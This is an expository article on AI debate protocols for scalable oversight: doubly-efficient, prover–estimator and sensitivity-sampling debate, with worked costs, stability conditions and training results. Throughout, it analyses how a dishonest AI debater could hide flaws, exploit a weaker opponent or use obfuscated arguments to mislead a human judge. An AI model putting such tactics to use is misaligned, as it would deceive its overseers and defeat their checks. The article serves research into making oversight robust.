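At each step, Alice states the probability that the answer is yes, and the players use that probability to draw an answer together. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, and the answer is yes if the result is no larger than Alice's probability. For example, if Alice states 0.75 and the players pick 0.7 and 0.6, the sum of 1.3 becomes 0.3, so the answer is yes. If either player picks at random, the result is random too, so a dishonest player cannot steer the computation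 by choosing a convenient number.

Bob may stop the debate at any step and object to Alice's probability. The judge then puts the question to many raters. In the caffeine example, if Alice has said that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a study, she wins when the share of raters who find one is close enough to that figure. If Bob never objects, the last entry decides the debate.

Estimating probabilities always introduces small errors, which might add up to a wrong answer over a million steps. The theorem limits this with the Lipschitz constant, K. If each answer's probability changes by at most some small amount, the probability that M outputs "yes" may change by at most K times that amount. With K = 10, errors of 0.1 percentage points in the individual answers change the final probability by at most one percentage point.

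Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain K by comparing two ways of summarizing a yes-or-no poll. The first is the average. If each person's probability of saying yes changes by 0.1 points, the average changes by at most 0.1 points, so K is 1. The second is whether the number of yes answers is odd, which changes whenever a single answer does. With 1,000 people, K for this summary is about 1,000. If their answers are certain and each person is then given a 0.1% chance of answering the other way, the result will be wrong about 43% of the time, nearly as often as a coin toss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that asking for such a fragile statistic is hardly meaningful, since even real human answers would not settle it reliably.

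The proof uses this sturdiness to limit the effect of Alice's lies. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up. With high probability, Bob's objections make a dishonest Alice lose if she shifts any probability by 1/d or more. Smaller shifts are equivalent to consulting a slightly different crowd of people, and M's output for that crowd differs from its true output by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. A program that outputs yes with probability 2/3 therefore still does so at least 66% of the time. After allowing for unlucky samples, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest one with probability at most 2/5.

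The bounds for the three protocols are:

| Protocol | Honest player's time | Judge's time | Judge's oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Full transcript | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Noisy judgment | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

The factor of K² appears because halving the error of a poll takes four times as many people. For any program of T steps, K is at most proportional to T. If K grows as fast as the square root of T, the judge's queries grow as fast as T, and the debate saves no human judgment.

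### What the constants come to

When K does not grow with T, the number of human judgments is constant, but in the printed protocol that constant is very large. After an objection, the judge draws r = 192d² log 100 samples. With K = 1, d is 150, so r is about 20 million if the logarithm is natural. Asking people at every step of M would take at most one answer per step, or a million answers if M has a million steps. The printed protocol is therefore certain to save human judgment only when M has more than about 20 million steps.

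The honest players do much more computation. Each of them estimates the probability at every step from 192d² log(100T) predicted human answers, which is about 80 million when T is one million. Over the whole program, each makes about 80 trillion predictions, compared with at most a million for an ordinary run of M. Honest play therefore takes about 80 million times as much computation as solving the problem directly. The overhead relative to the opponent can be just as large, since a dishonest Alice can make up a million probabilities without sampling anything.

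Most of this computation is needed for precision. The judge rules against Alice if her probability differs from the sampled share by 1/(4d) or more, which is one-sixth of a percentage point when d is 150. Telling 75% from 74.8% takes millions of answers, whereas a few dozen would expose an Alice who says 75% when the truth is 25%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were proving how the computation grows, and did not try to make the constants small. Hoeffding's inequality, a tighter standard bound, would alone cut the samples by a factor of six, to about 3.3 million for the judge. A language model can also state a probability directly instead of simulating 80 million respondents. It might then need close to one prediction per step, but the proof would require that prediction to be accurate to within a twelfth of a percentage point. But a program with K = 10 needs 100 times as many samples as one with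 K = 1.

The researchers also wrote the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Its constants differ from the printed ones, and the researchers advise trusting the Lean version in case of doubt. The figure of 20 million therefore applies to the protocol as printed. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's description, the checked proof covers correctness and counts only oracle queries as time, so it leaves out the bookkeeping behind part of the running time. It also requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate rather than for all inputs, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

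In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) posted code for discussion that makes the coin toss a fixed part of the protocol, so neither player influences it. When a mathematician asked about the 3/5, Irving replied that all that matters about these success probabilities is that they exceed one half. This is true in principle, because repeating the debate can bring them close to 1. Getting from 60% to 99% takes about 130 debates, which multiplies the players' work, and potentially the judge's, by about 130.

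### Which problems the guarantee covers

When human answers are predictable, the honest side beats a liar with unlimited computation, and its overhead relative to running M directly is at most a constant times log T. In the transcript protocol, the same bound holds relative to the opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues envisage the debate still running after training, without human judges, with users trusting Alice's output as long as Bob does not object. The developer would then need at least two runs of M for each answer.

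The main limitation is that T counts the steps of a computation that people could check in full, given enough time, rather than the steps the AI would take by itself. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some AI reasoning has no human-checkable version. The reply relies on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that one standard kind of computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Since human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, the human-checkable version should be only polynomially longer. But even a polynomial increase can be too large to be practical, because the checkable argument for a shortcut learned in training might be about as long as the training dataset.

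The theorems also don't count the computation needed to find a solution. In an extended version of the protocol, Alice proposes a solution, such as a research plan with a justification for each part, and M only checks it. The same kind of guarantee holds for defending and refuting claims, but T is now the time needed to check the solution, and the theorem assumes the honest players already have the solution. Suppose the question is whether a university can schedule its exams without clashes, and checking a timetable takes a million steps. Alice can defend a good timetable with about 20 million operations, but she might need years to find one. Until she does, she cannot win, even if her claim that one exists is true.

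Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether some intermediate model would give the honest player an efficient strategy even when the human-checkable transcript is too long to write. Alice could write out only her own short computation and expand just the step that Bob disputes, but this brings back obfuscated arguments, because Bob has to know which of her steps to dispute. If she takes 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 that a person can check, she would write 2,000 entries instead of a million, but Bob would have to pick the right step out of 1,000.

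## Prover–estimator debate, which asks for probabilities instead of the flaw

Prover-estimator debate returns to recursive decomposition, so Alice does not need the full transcript. Bob states how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than choosing the one he thinks is false. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong, and in which direction. When neither player can locate the flaw, Alice cannot show that any particular probability is wrong.

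Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras released the protocol in a June 2025 preprint, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Its main theorem contained an error, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in the July 2026 version. The correction changed the definition of a stable argument, the scale of the rewards and the bound on Bob's computation.

### The rules of a round

Before the first round, Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a random yes or no with that probability, and Alice earns a small starting reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then has five moves:

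1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. They can depend on one another, so he may say that the second is probably true if the first is false.
4. The protocol draws "true" or "false" for each sub-claim from Bob's probabilities, and the agreed rule combines the draws into a verdict on the current claim.
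5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim of the next round.

Alice's reward for the round is

stake × direction × (verdict − Bob's earlier probability)

The verdict counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. The direction is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob receives the negative of her reward. Suppose he gave the current claim a 90% probability, but his probabilities for the sub-claims imply only 60%. On average, Alice earns 0.3 times the stake if she said 90% was too high and loses the same amount if she said it was too low.

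In the last round, the judge rules on the remaining claim, and this ruling replaces the random verdict. Alice can therefore gain when Bob's successive probabilities are inconsistent or when Bob disagrees with the judge, but in both cases she has to predict the direction of his error.

The stake grows by a factor of ρ each round and reaches 1 when the judge rules. The number ρ measures how strongly errors about sub-claims can affect the verdict on the main claim. With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, the starting reward is 1/256, and the stakes are then 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

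### A flaw that neither player can find

Alice argues that RSA-2048 is prime by denying that any of ten intervals contains a factor. Bob knows from his quick test that she is wrong, so he gives her claim a probability of zero. Because he does not know which interval holds the factor, he states that exactly one of the ten denials is false and that each has a chance of 1/q, or 10%, of being the false one. Every draw from these probabilities includes one false denial and so makes the main claim false. This agrees with the probability of zero he gave it, so Alice earns nothing from inconsistency.

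Alice then has to pick a denial and challenge the 90% that Bob gave it. Suppose for simplicity that the judge can check the interval straight away. If Alice says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the denial is true and loses 0.9 in the tenth. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" reverses the gains and losses, so the average is again zero. Under the original rules, she would have won nine debates out of ten from the same position.

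Adding more levels doesn't help her. If she divides the chosen interval into ten smaller ones, Bob gives each a 1% chance of containing the factor, so the total still matches the 10% he gave before. He has done one primality test and some division by ten, without having to factor anything.

This case is unusually easy for Bob because the uncertainty is spread evenly. In most arguments, some sub-claims look more doubtful than others. If Bob gave them all the same probability, Alice could gain an advantage by picking the one that looks most doubtful. A general proof has to show how Bob can choose probabilities that account for every pattern Alice might notice.

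### Why lying earns almost nothing

The proof borrows an idea from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), in which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues ask when predictions are as good as the truth to an observer with limited abilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain each day. A critic sees the forecasts alongside either the real weather or the results of weighted coin tosses that come up "rain" 30% of the time. If the critic cannot tell which one it was shown, the forecasts are indistinguishable from the truth for that critic, although a meteorologist might spot the difference.

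In the debate, an observer is a test f, which takes a question, a set of answers to the sub-claims and Bob's probabilities, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, up to an error δ, if every test in a chosen class satisfies

|average of f with the true answers − average of f with answers drawn from Bob's probabilities| < δ

The averages are taken over the questions that come up in training. The class of tests consists of small computations that can call Alice's strategy a few times, so it includes her method of choosing a sub-claim and a direction. If her choices earned her a substantial profit from Bob's errors, those choices would be a test that distinguishes his probabilities from the truth. So if Bob passes every test, her profit can average at most 2δ per round.

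Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct this Bob by repeated correction. They start with a Bob who treats all 2<sup>q</sup> combinations of true and false sub-claims as equally likely. If some test distinguishes his probabilities from the truth by δ or more, they shift the probabilities slightly to reduce that difference, then look for another test that succeeds. This is online gradient descent, a standard method for improving numbers in small steps when the objective can change at each step. Known bounds on its speed imply that the number of corrections needed grows as 1/δ². The finished Bob is essentially a list of corrections. Given a new question, he goes through the list, consults Alice's strategy at each entry, and adds up the shifts.

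Theorem 6.1 combines these bounds over the whole debate. For any strategy that Alice commits to, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to less than

(share of questions Alice answers correctly) ÷ ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η

The first term comes from the starting reward, and η is a margin that we can make as small as we like by giving Bob more computation. Bob's circuit, in which each gate may call Alice, has size O(q · 2<sup>3q</sup> · n · d²/η²), where n is the length of the question. The factor of 2<sup>3q</sup> appears because he tracks a probability for every combination of answers to the sub-claims. The factor of d²/η² appears because the margin has to cover d rounds, and halving the margin takes four times as many corrections.

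Bob's ability to call Alice matters as much as the size of his circuit. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two players share the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would, and that the guarantee would fail if Alice were a stronger or very different model. Alice could then steer the debate toward sub-claims she knew more about than Bob did.

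### What an honest prover has to supply

An honest Alice earns about 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on average against any Bob, however much he computes, if her arguments meet two conditions on nearly all questions.

The first condition is that Alice knows the right answer to every sub-claim she might put forward. Irving explained that without this condition, one could rewrite almost any problem in an algebraic form that spreads each fact over many values. In theory, this would supply plenty of independent evidence, but Alice might be unable to compute the values.

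The second condition is ρ-stability. If Bob's probability for each sub-claim is within ε of the truth, the rule must give the wrong verdict with probability at most ρε. The smallest ρ that satisfies this is called fractional block sensitivity in query complexity.

The 2025 definition required Bob to be within ε on each sub-claim for every possible set of answers to the earlier ones. The July 2026 correction requires only his overall probability for each sub-claim to be within ε, so the definition also covers errors that occur together.

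For example, suppose a claim holds if at least two of three pieces of evidence are sound, and in fact all three are. With ε = 10%, the old definition let Bob say that each piece fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, so the claim fails only 2.8% of the time. Under the new definition, he can say that the failures come in pairs, with each of the three possible pairs failing 5% of the time. Each piece still fails 10% of the time, but the claim now fails 15% of the time.

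This argument has a ρ of about 0.3 under the old definition, so it shrinks errors, but a ρ of 1.5 under the corrected one, so it magnifies them. The 2025 theorem required errors to at least halve at each level. Under the corrected definition, however, ρ is at least 1 for any split whose verdict depends on the sub-claims, because Bob can always pick a set of sub-claims whose failure would overturn the verdict and say that they all fail together.

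Growing stakes compensate for this magnification. Suppose ρ is 1.5 and Bob understates a true claim by 30 percentage points. To keep his probabilities consistent, he has to be wrong by at least 20 points on some sub-claim, and an honest Alice picks the one where he is furthest off. The error is two-thirds as large, but the stake is 1.5 times as large, so the penalty is the same. He can keep passing the error down the tree, but he is penalized at the level where he stops, or at the latest when the judge rules. His only gain is part of the starting reward, which has a smaller stake than any round, so he would have done better to tell the truth.

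### Honest arguments that lose

Suppose Alice has a true claim, supported by an argument with 1,000 steps that all have to be correct. The stakes are set for ρ = 4, and the judge can check any single step. Bob gives the claim a probability of zero. He insists that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each step a 99.9% probability of being correct. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice earns nothing in the first round. She then picks a step and says 99.9% is too low, and the judge confirms that the step is correct. This earns her 0.001, compared with the 0.0625 she would have earned against an honest Bob.

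Bob's tactic here also defeated the false claim about RSA-2048. He does not need to know whether the argument is sound, because the protocol gives Alice almost no way to gain from a small doubt about each of many steps. Setting ρ to 1,000 would protect her, since that is the true ρ of an argument in which all 1,000 steps matter. But it would also increase the computation needed for Bob's side of the guarantee by many orders of magnitude, and with only 1,000 steps he could check them all.

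Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If Alice has only fragile arguments, she fails to win credit for true answers, but the bound on a lying Alice still holds. Applied to the judge's dilemma over long, unrefuted arguments, the protocol rejects fragile arguments whether or not they are true, and accepts a true claim if it has a sturdy argument.

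How much this protocol solves depends on how often true claims have sturdy arguments. Commenting on the 2025 post, Barnes called the technical work impressive but said it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for oversight by decomposition. The protocol ruled out proofs that need every step to be correct, and it did not solve the examples that first raised the problem. The corrected version allows such proofs in principle, but only with a ρ as large as the number of steps. Barnes also acknowledged that the human debaters in the physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

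Independent evidence is the main known source of stability. The 2025 paper adapts a method that John von Neumann devised for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Wherever the argument needs one human judgment, Alice supplies several separate pieces of evidence, and the majority determines the result. In code review, she might provide enough overlapping tests that the code would probably still be correct even if a few of them proved nothing.

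However, the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. If ten studies rely on the same dataset, a majority of them is no stronger evidence than one study, and an error in the dataset can make a false claim look well supported. A developer who relies on this method therefore needs the evidence to be independent for safety as well as usefulness.

Some questions have little independent evidence to draw on. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at the UK AI Security Institute, suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct. Arguments about which proof a textbook would use depend on what seems natural or clear, and Pfau could not say what would count as independent evidence for that.

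The institute (AISI) expects most practical computations to include at least one unstable step. For example, an AI may first have to work out what a vague question means, and if it gets this wrong, more evidence won't repair the argument. The theorems assume the unstable steps are known to everyone, including Bob, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in natural language. It hopes that accidental mistakes in these steps will do less harm than deliberate ones, in which case avoiding the deliberate ones might require less stability, but nobody has yet formalized this.

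### How Bob's computation compares with Alice's

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol lets an honest debater win with computation comparable to the opponent's. This is plausible when Alice is the honest debater. In each round she answers q sub-claims and picks the one where Bob is furthest from the truth. A debate with three sub-claims per split and 20 levels therefore takes her about 60 answers, plus the work of writing the sub-claims.

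An honest Bob may need far more. The size of his circuit depends on η, and Theorem 6.2, which describes the equilibrium, requires a very small η. The starting reward separates an Alice who tells the truth from one who lies by only 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, so Bob's margin has to be smaller than that. The proof sets η = ε/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, and the bound on his circuit becomes

q · 2<sup>3q</sup> · n · d² · ρ<sup>2(d+1)</sup>/ε²

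The extra computation can be compared with checking all q<sup>d</sup> endpoints of the full tree, which would let Bob find the flaw and win under the original rules. Ignoring the other factors, ρ<sup>2(d+1)</sup> grows more slowly than q<sup>d</sup> only if ρ² is less than q. That favors splits with many sub-claims and low ρ, but the factor of 2<sup>3q</sup> makes them impractical. It is 512 for three sub-claims, about a billion for ten and about 10<sup>18</sup> for twenty.

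For example, the rule that at least two of three pieces of evidence must be sound has q = 3 and ρ = 1.5, which satisfies the condition because 1.5² is 2.25. The example uses a 1,000-bit question and an ε of 1%. It also sets all the constants hidden by the O to 1, which the theorem does not justify.

| Levels (d) | Endpoints of the full tree | Bound on Bob's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
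| 50 | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| 118 | 2.0 × 10<sup>56</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>56</sup> |

With 20 levels, the bound allows Bob about 40 billion times as much work as searching the whole tree would take. The bound falls below the size of the tree only at 118 levels, when both are far beyond any possible computer. Different constants would change that number of levels, but the ratio of the tree's size to the bound grows by only about a third per level, so it takes eight levels to grow tenfold.

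These figures are upper limits on the computation Bob needs. In the factoring example, he needed one primality test. The proof has to cover every strategy Alice might use, including ones far more complex than training is likely to produce, and a language model might reach good probabilities without anything like the list of corrections. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether any lower limit on Bob's computation exists when the stability parameters are fixed. Bob's computation is therefore "comparable" to Alice's in the theorist's sense that his circuit is polynomially larger than hers if q and ρ stay fixed and the number of levels grows as the logarithm of n. This meets the loose standard in the UK AI Security Institute's safety case sketch.

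The protocol gives a stronger training signal than the original rules. In the 20-level example, Alice earns more by telling the truth than by lying, by about 1/5,000 of the stake at the judge's ruling. Under the original rules, a Bob who picked sub-claims at random would catch a single hidden flaw about once in 3.5 billion debates. Training can detect an average difference of 1/5,000, although it may take a very large number of debates if individual rewards vary a lot. This comparison assumes that Bob already gives the probabilities that the theorem guarantees.

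### Whether training finds that Bob

Nobody can run the gradient descent in the proof, because each correction requires comparing Bob's probabilities with the true answers to the sub-claims, and computing those answers could take exponential time. Applying the corrections is comparatively quick, so the theorem shows that a Bob of limited size exists, but it doesn't give a usable way to find one. Ordinary training would have to produce a similar Bob from the rewards alone.

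*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gap between existence and learning can arise in debate generally. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the players know how the judge decides. In this paper's model, they know only a set of possible judges, and after each debate they see the verdict but never the true answer. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that two opposing debaters cannot learn to answer, although two cooperating debaters can learn to do so after a constant number of mistakes.

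Lechner and colleagues also find that learning through debate can be very sensitive to judging errors. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true labels, 20 corrupted labels add roughly 20 mistakes in the long run. In debate, some problems take ten mistakes to learn with a perfect judge, but 20 misjudged rounds can force the learner to make on the order of 200. They did not study prover–estimator debate specifically, so their examples do not show that it will fail, but the theorem for prover–estimator debate gives no protection against such cases.

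The guarantee is for a Stackelberg equilibrium, so the winning Bob is built for one particular Alice and has to keep adapting as her strategy changes during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she usually learns from debates against a near-best reply. These extra updates add to the computation that honest play requires during training.

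In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried a version of this on questions about long reading passages. They started Alice and Bob from the same language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and updated Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth. They used larger commercial models in place of the human judge. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behavior barely changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to train for 120 iterations.

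Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives and the way models learn, not merely to scale. Their evidence is weak. Alice's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim she was supposed to split, and Bob often gave probabilities near 50% even though he could see the passage. Because these models could not perform the basic moves, their behavior is little evidence of how the rewards would affect more capable models. The debates were also shallow, and none of the tests included a deliberately hidden flaw.

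Their Bob also had an easier task than the protocol requires. They trained him directly on the judge models' labels for the sub-claims, but in a real application nobody would have labels for the hard sub-claims in the middle of the tree. He still did not become well calibrated, which suggests that estimating such probabilities is difficult for small models, apart from any contest with Alice.

Even a successfully trained pair would be reliable only on average. At the equilibrium in Theorem 6.2, Alice answers less than a fraction 5ε of questions wrongly. If ε is 1%, she could be wrong on almost one question in twenty, and a developer cannot reliably tell from the outcome of a single debate whether her answer is wrong. The developer can instead monitor her average reward. If it stays close to 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> while Bob is playing near his best, she must be right most of the time. But a lying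 Alice could earn just as much against a badly trained Bob, so the developer would first need other evidence that Bob is good enough.

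## Sampling sub-claims by sensitivity, and the lower bound

In prover–estimator debate, Bob must assign good probabilities to sub-claims, and he must have learned to do so against one particular Alice. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that doesn't require him to assign probabilities or decide whether a sub-claim is true. Bob looks only at how Alice's answers combine into her verdict. If a few wrong answers could overturn the verdict too easily, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

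### How easily wrong answers can hide

A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers in the set would change the verdict under the agreed rule. Suppose the rule requires at least two of three pieces of evidence to be sound, and Alice says all three are. Then any two pieces form a sensitive block, and so do all three.

Bob wants to choose a sub-claim to examine so that he has a fair chance of landing in whichever block Alice has answered wrongly. He gives each sub-claim a weight, keeping the total as small as he can while the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Here a weight of 1/2 on each sub-claim is enough, for a total of 1.5. If he picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he lands in the wrong block with probability at least 1/1.5 = 2/3.

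A liar instead wants to make the verdict wrong while keeping each answer as likely as possible to be right. With three pieces of evidence, she can pick one of the three pairs at random and lie about both members. Each answer is then wrong two times in three, and no other way of spreading the lies does better. Bob's best guarantee is also two in three.

That number is 1/ρ, where ρ is the fractional block sensitivity of the split. Each side's problem is a linear program, meaning that it maximizes or minimizes a sum subject to limits on other sums:

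- The liar gives each sensitive block B a weight w<sub>B</sub> ≥ 0. For every sub-claim, the weights of the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. She maximizes the total weight.
- Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight t<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0. In every sensitive block, the weights must add up to at least 1. He minimizes the total weight.

The liar's program defines ρ, and Bob's program is its dual. A standard theorem guarantees that the two have the same optimum. The stability parameter in prover–estimator debate is also ρ.

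The word "fractional" refers to the weights. If every w<sub>B</sub> had to be 0 or 1, the liar's program would find the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap, which is ordinary block sensitivity. This is 1 in the example, because any two pairs of evidence share a member. Certificate complexity, the number of answers needed to settle the verdict with certainty, is 2. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Ambainis, Prūsis and Vihrovs, 2018) explains that the fractional measure always lies between block sensitivity and certificate complexity. *Quantum Certificate Complexity* (Aaronson, 2008) used weights similar to Bob's earlier, in studying a verifier that looks at each bit of an input with its own probability and rejects if any bit differs from what it expected.

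### A round of the debate

The developer sets a limit on ρ in advance, and Alice answers the main question. Each round then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and answers each one. If the rule does not turn her answers into the verdict she is defending, she loses at once.
2. Bob solves his linear program for her answers. If ρ exceeds the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks sub-claim i with probability t<sub>i</sub> divided by the sum of all the weights, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

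After d rounds, the judge answers the question that remains, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

When Alice defends a false answer, some of her answers to the sub-claims are wrong. Correcting them all would change the rule's verdict from hers to the true one, so these sub-claims form a sensitive block. Bob doesn't know which block it is, but his weights add up to at least 1 in every sensitive block and to at most ρ overall, so he picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ. She then has to defend that answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the judge faces a false answer with probability at least ρ<sup>−d</sup>.

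An honest Alice wins every run if she can answer every sub-claim correctly and keep each split within the limit, so one loss is enough to reject her answer. For a question of length n, about ρ<sup>d</sup> · log n runs reduce the chance of accepting a false answer to about 1/n.

### When a majority of papers decides

Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent that has written a paper in quantitative social science. One claim in the paper is that a certain statistical assumption is justified, and the judge will accept this if most of the published literature supports it. Each sub-claim is that a particular published paper is correct and supports the assumption. Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers do.

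If the majority in fact does not, she must have misreported at least one-sixth of all the papers, and these are among the two-thirds she counts in support. Bob picks at random from that two-thirds, so his chance of finding a misreported one is (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4, and ρ is 4.

The value of 4 applies to a large literature. With 99 papers, Alice counts 66 in support, and she would lose the majority if 17 of these were wrong, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.88, which is just under a limit of 4. If she could honestly count only 65, ρ would be 4.06 and she would lose without Bob examining any papers.

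The size of her claimed majority makes a large difference, as the table shows for a tree in which every split looks the same:

| Rule | Papers Alice counts in support | Wrong answers needed to overturn the verdict | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 | 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 8 |
| Majority of 99 | 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 59 |
| Majority of 99 | 55 | 6 | 9.17 | 770 |
| Majority of 99 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
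| All 99 required | 99 | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

A dishonest Alice can make her majority look safer by claiming more support, but then she has to tell more lies to get a false verdict, so Bob is more likely to find one.

With a limit of 4 and three levels, ρ<sup>d</sup> is 64, while the full tree has q<sup>d</sup> = 970,299 endpoints. Each run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64, so 293 runs, which take 293 human judgments, catch it with 99% probability. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same tree with one human judgment, but Alice would have to write out all 970,299 endpoints. In 293 runs of the new protocol, she answers about 87,000 sub-claims. The gap widens quickly with depth. At six levels, ρ<sup>d</sup> is 4,096 and the tree has about 941 billion endpoints.

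A developer can accept closer majorities by raising the limit. With a limit of 10, Alice can argue from as few as 55 of the 99 papers, but reaching 99% confidence then takes about 4,600 runs at three levels.

### What each side has to compute

In each of the d rounds, an honest Alice writes one split and answers q sub-claims. If she needs time T<sub>D</sub> to write a split and time T to answer any single claim in the tree, her time per run is O(d · (T<sub>D</sub> + qT)).

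If writing a split and answering a claim each take her a minute, a run with q = 99 and d = 3 takes 3 × (1 + 99) = 300 minutes. Answering the main question without a debate takes one minute, so her overhead is a factor of 300 for one run and about 88,000 for 293 runs. It should be lower in practice, because she can reuse splits from earlier runs and because T is the time for the hardest claim in the tree, while claims near the bottom are usually easier.

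Bob answers no sub-claims, but he has to solve the linear program, which has one constraint for every sensitive block. When Alice counts 66 of 99 papers in support, there are about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> sensitive blocks of 17 supporting papers. Bob doesn't have to go through them because a majority vote treats all papers alike, so equal weights of 1/17 are optimal. An arbitrary rule on 99 sub-claims may allow no such shortcut. Li and colleagues describe Bob's strategy as efficiently computable but give no running time for the program. With ten sub-claims there are at most 1,023 blocks, which any computer can handle.

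Judge errors are a more practical worry. The proof treats human judgment as a fixed function that is always correct at an endpoint. If the judge instead rules wrongly 1% of the time, an honest Alice gets through 293 runs without a loss only about 5% of the time. The developer could count Alice's losses instead of rejecting her at the first one, since an honest Alice would lose 1% of runs and a dishonest one at least 2.5%. Telling these two rates apart with 99% confidence takes roughly 1,500 runs.

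Alice's own mistakes cause the same difficulty. If she wrongly counts one paper among the 66, her conclusion still stands, but Bob picks that paper in one run out of 66 on average. She then has to defend a false sub-claim with two levels to go, and loses at least one time in 16. Over 293 runs, this one mistake makes her lose the debate at least 24% of the time.

### Compared with prover–estimator debate

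Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question, not only on average, so it covers a false answer even when most answers are true. The new protocol also makes honesty a dominant strategy for both players. Bob's weights depend on the split he is given, not on how Alice tends to play, so he doesn't have to learn a new strategy each time training changes hers.

Bob's computation also falls far. For example, suppose the rule is that two of three pieces of evidence must be sound, all three are sound, and there are 20 levels of splitting. The proof for prover–estimator debate allowed Bob a circuit of about 10<sup>20</sup> gates in this case, with hidden constants set to 1. With sampling, ρ<sup>d</sup> is 1.5<sup>20</sup>, or about 3,300, so around 15,300 runs give 99% confidence. Bob solves 20 linear programs with three variables in each run, or about 300,000 in all.

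But each run ends with a human judgment, and few developers would pay for 15,300 of them to settle one question. During training they could spread the runs over many questions, since a lying Alice loses one run in 3,300 on average and an honest one loses none. This signal is about as weak as the one from prover–estimator debate in the same example, where truth-telling earned Alice an advantage of 1/5,000 of the final stake. The improvement is therefore in what Bob has to compute and in the kind of guarantee, with almost no reduction in the number of debates training needs. Li and colleagues report no experiments, so nobody knows how well language models would learn either role.

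### When every step has to be right

If the rule requires all q sub-claims to be true, each one is a sensitive block by itself. Bob has to give each a weight of 1, so ρ equals q. His best strategy is to pick at random, which finds a single flaw with probability 1/q, the same as under the original rules of recursive debate.

Alice's ten denials about the factors of RSA-2048 are an argument of this kind, so with a limit of 4 she loses in the first round, without Bob having to run a primality test.

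An honest Alice with a mathematical proof loses in the same way. If the proof has 1,000 steps, grouping them by tens over three levels lowers ρ from 1,000 to 10, but ρ<sup>d</sup> is still 10³ = 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the natural way to split a claim about a program's transcript as making two claims, that the first half is correct and that the second half is correct. Repeatedly halving a transcript of T steps gives ρ = 2 and d = log₂ T, so ρ<sup>d</sup> is T, and Bob might as well check every step.

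They hope that most questions fall into two groups: those that depend precisely on every step, such as proofs, and those that rest on noisy evidence, such as most empirical science. Debaters could then supply computer-checked proofs in Lean for the mathematical parts and debate the rest. But many real arguments mix the two, and an informal argument in law or engineering can depend on every step even though a proof checker couldn't read it.

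As in prover–estimator debate, rejecting fragile arguments makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. UK AISI considered such a protocol not very useful if a large share of important questions have no sturdy argument.

### Why no protocol can search less

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can accept fragile arguments without so many runs, as long as human judgment is a black box that anyone can query but nobody can inspect.

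The proof treats Bob and the judge as a single honest checker, which can see Alice's entire tree and can talk to her and compute without limit. Only questions to the oracle count. These include Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so the bound covers his predictions of human answers as well as the answers that real people give. It therefore applies to the honest side's computation, not only to human time.

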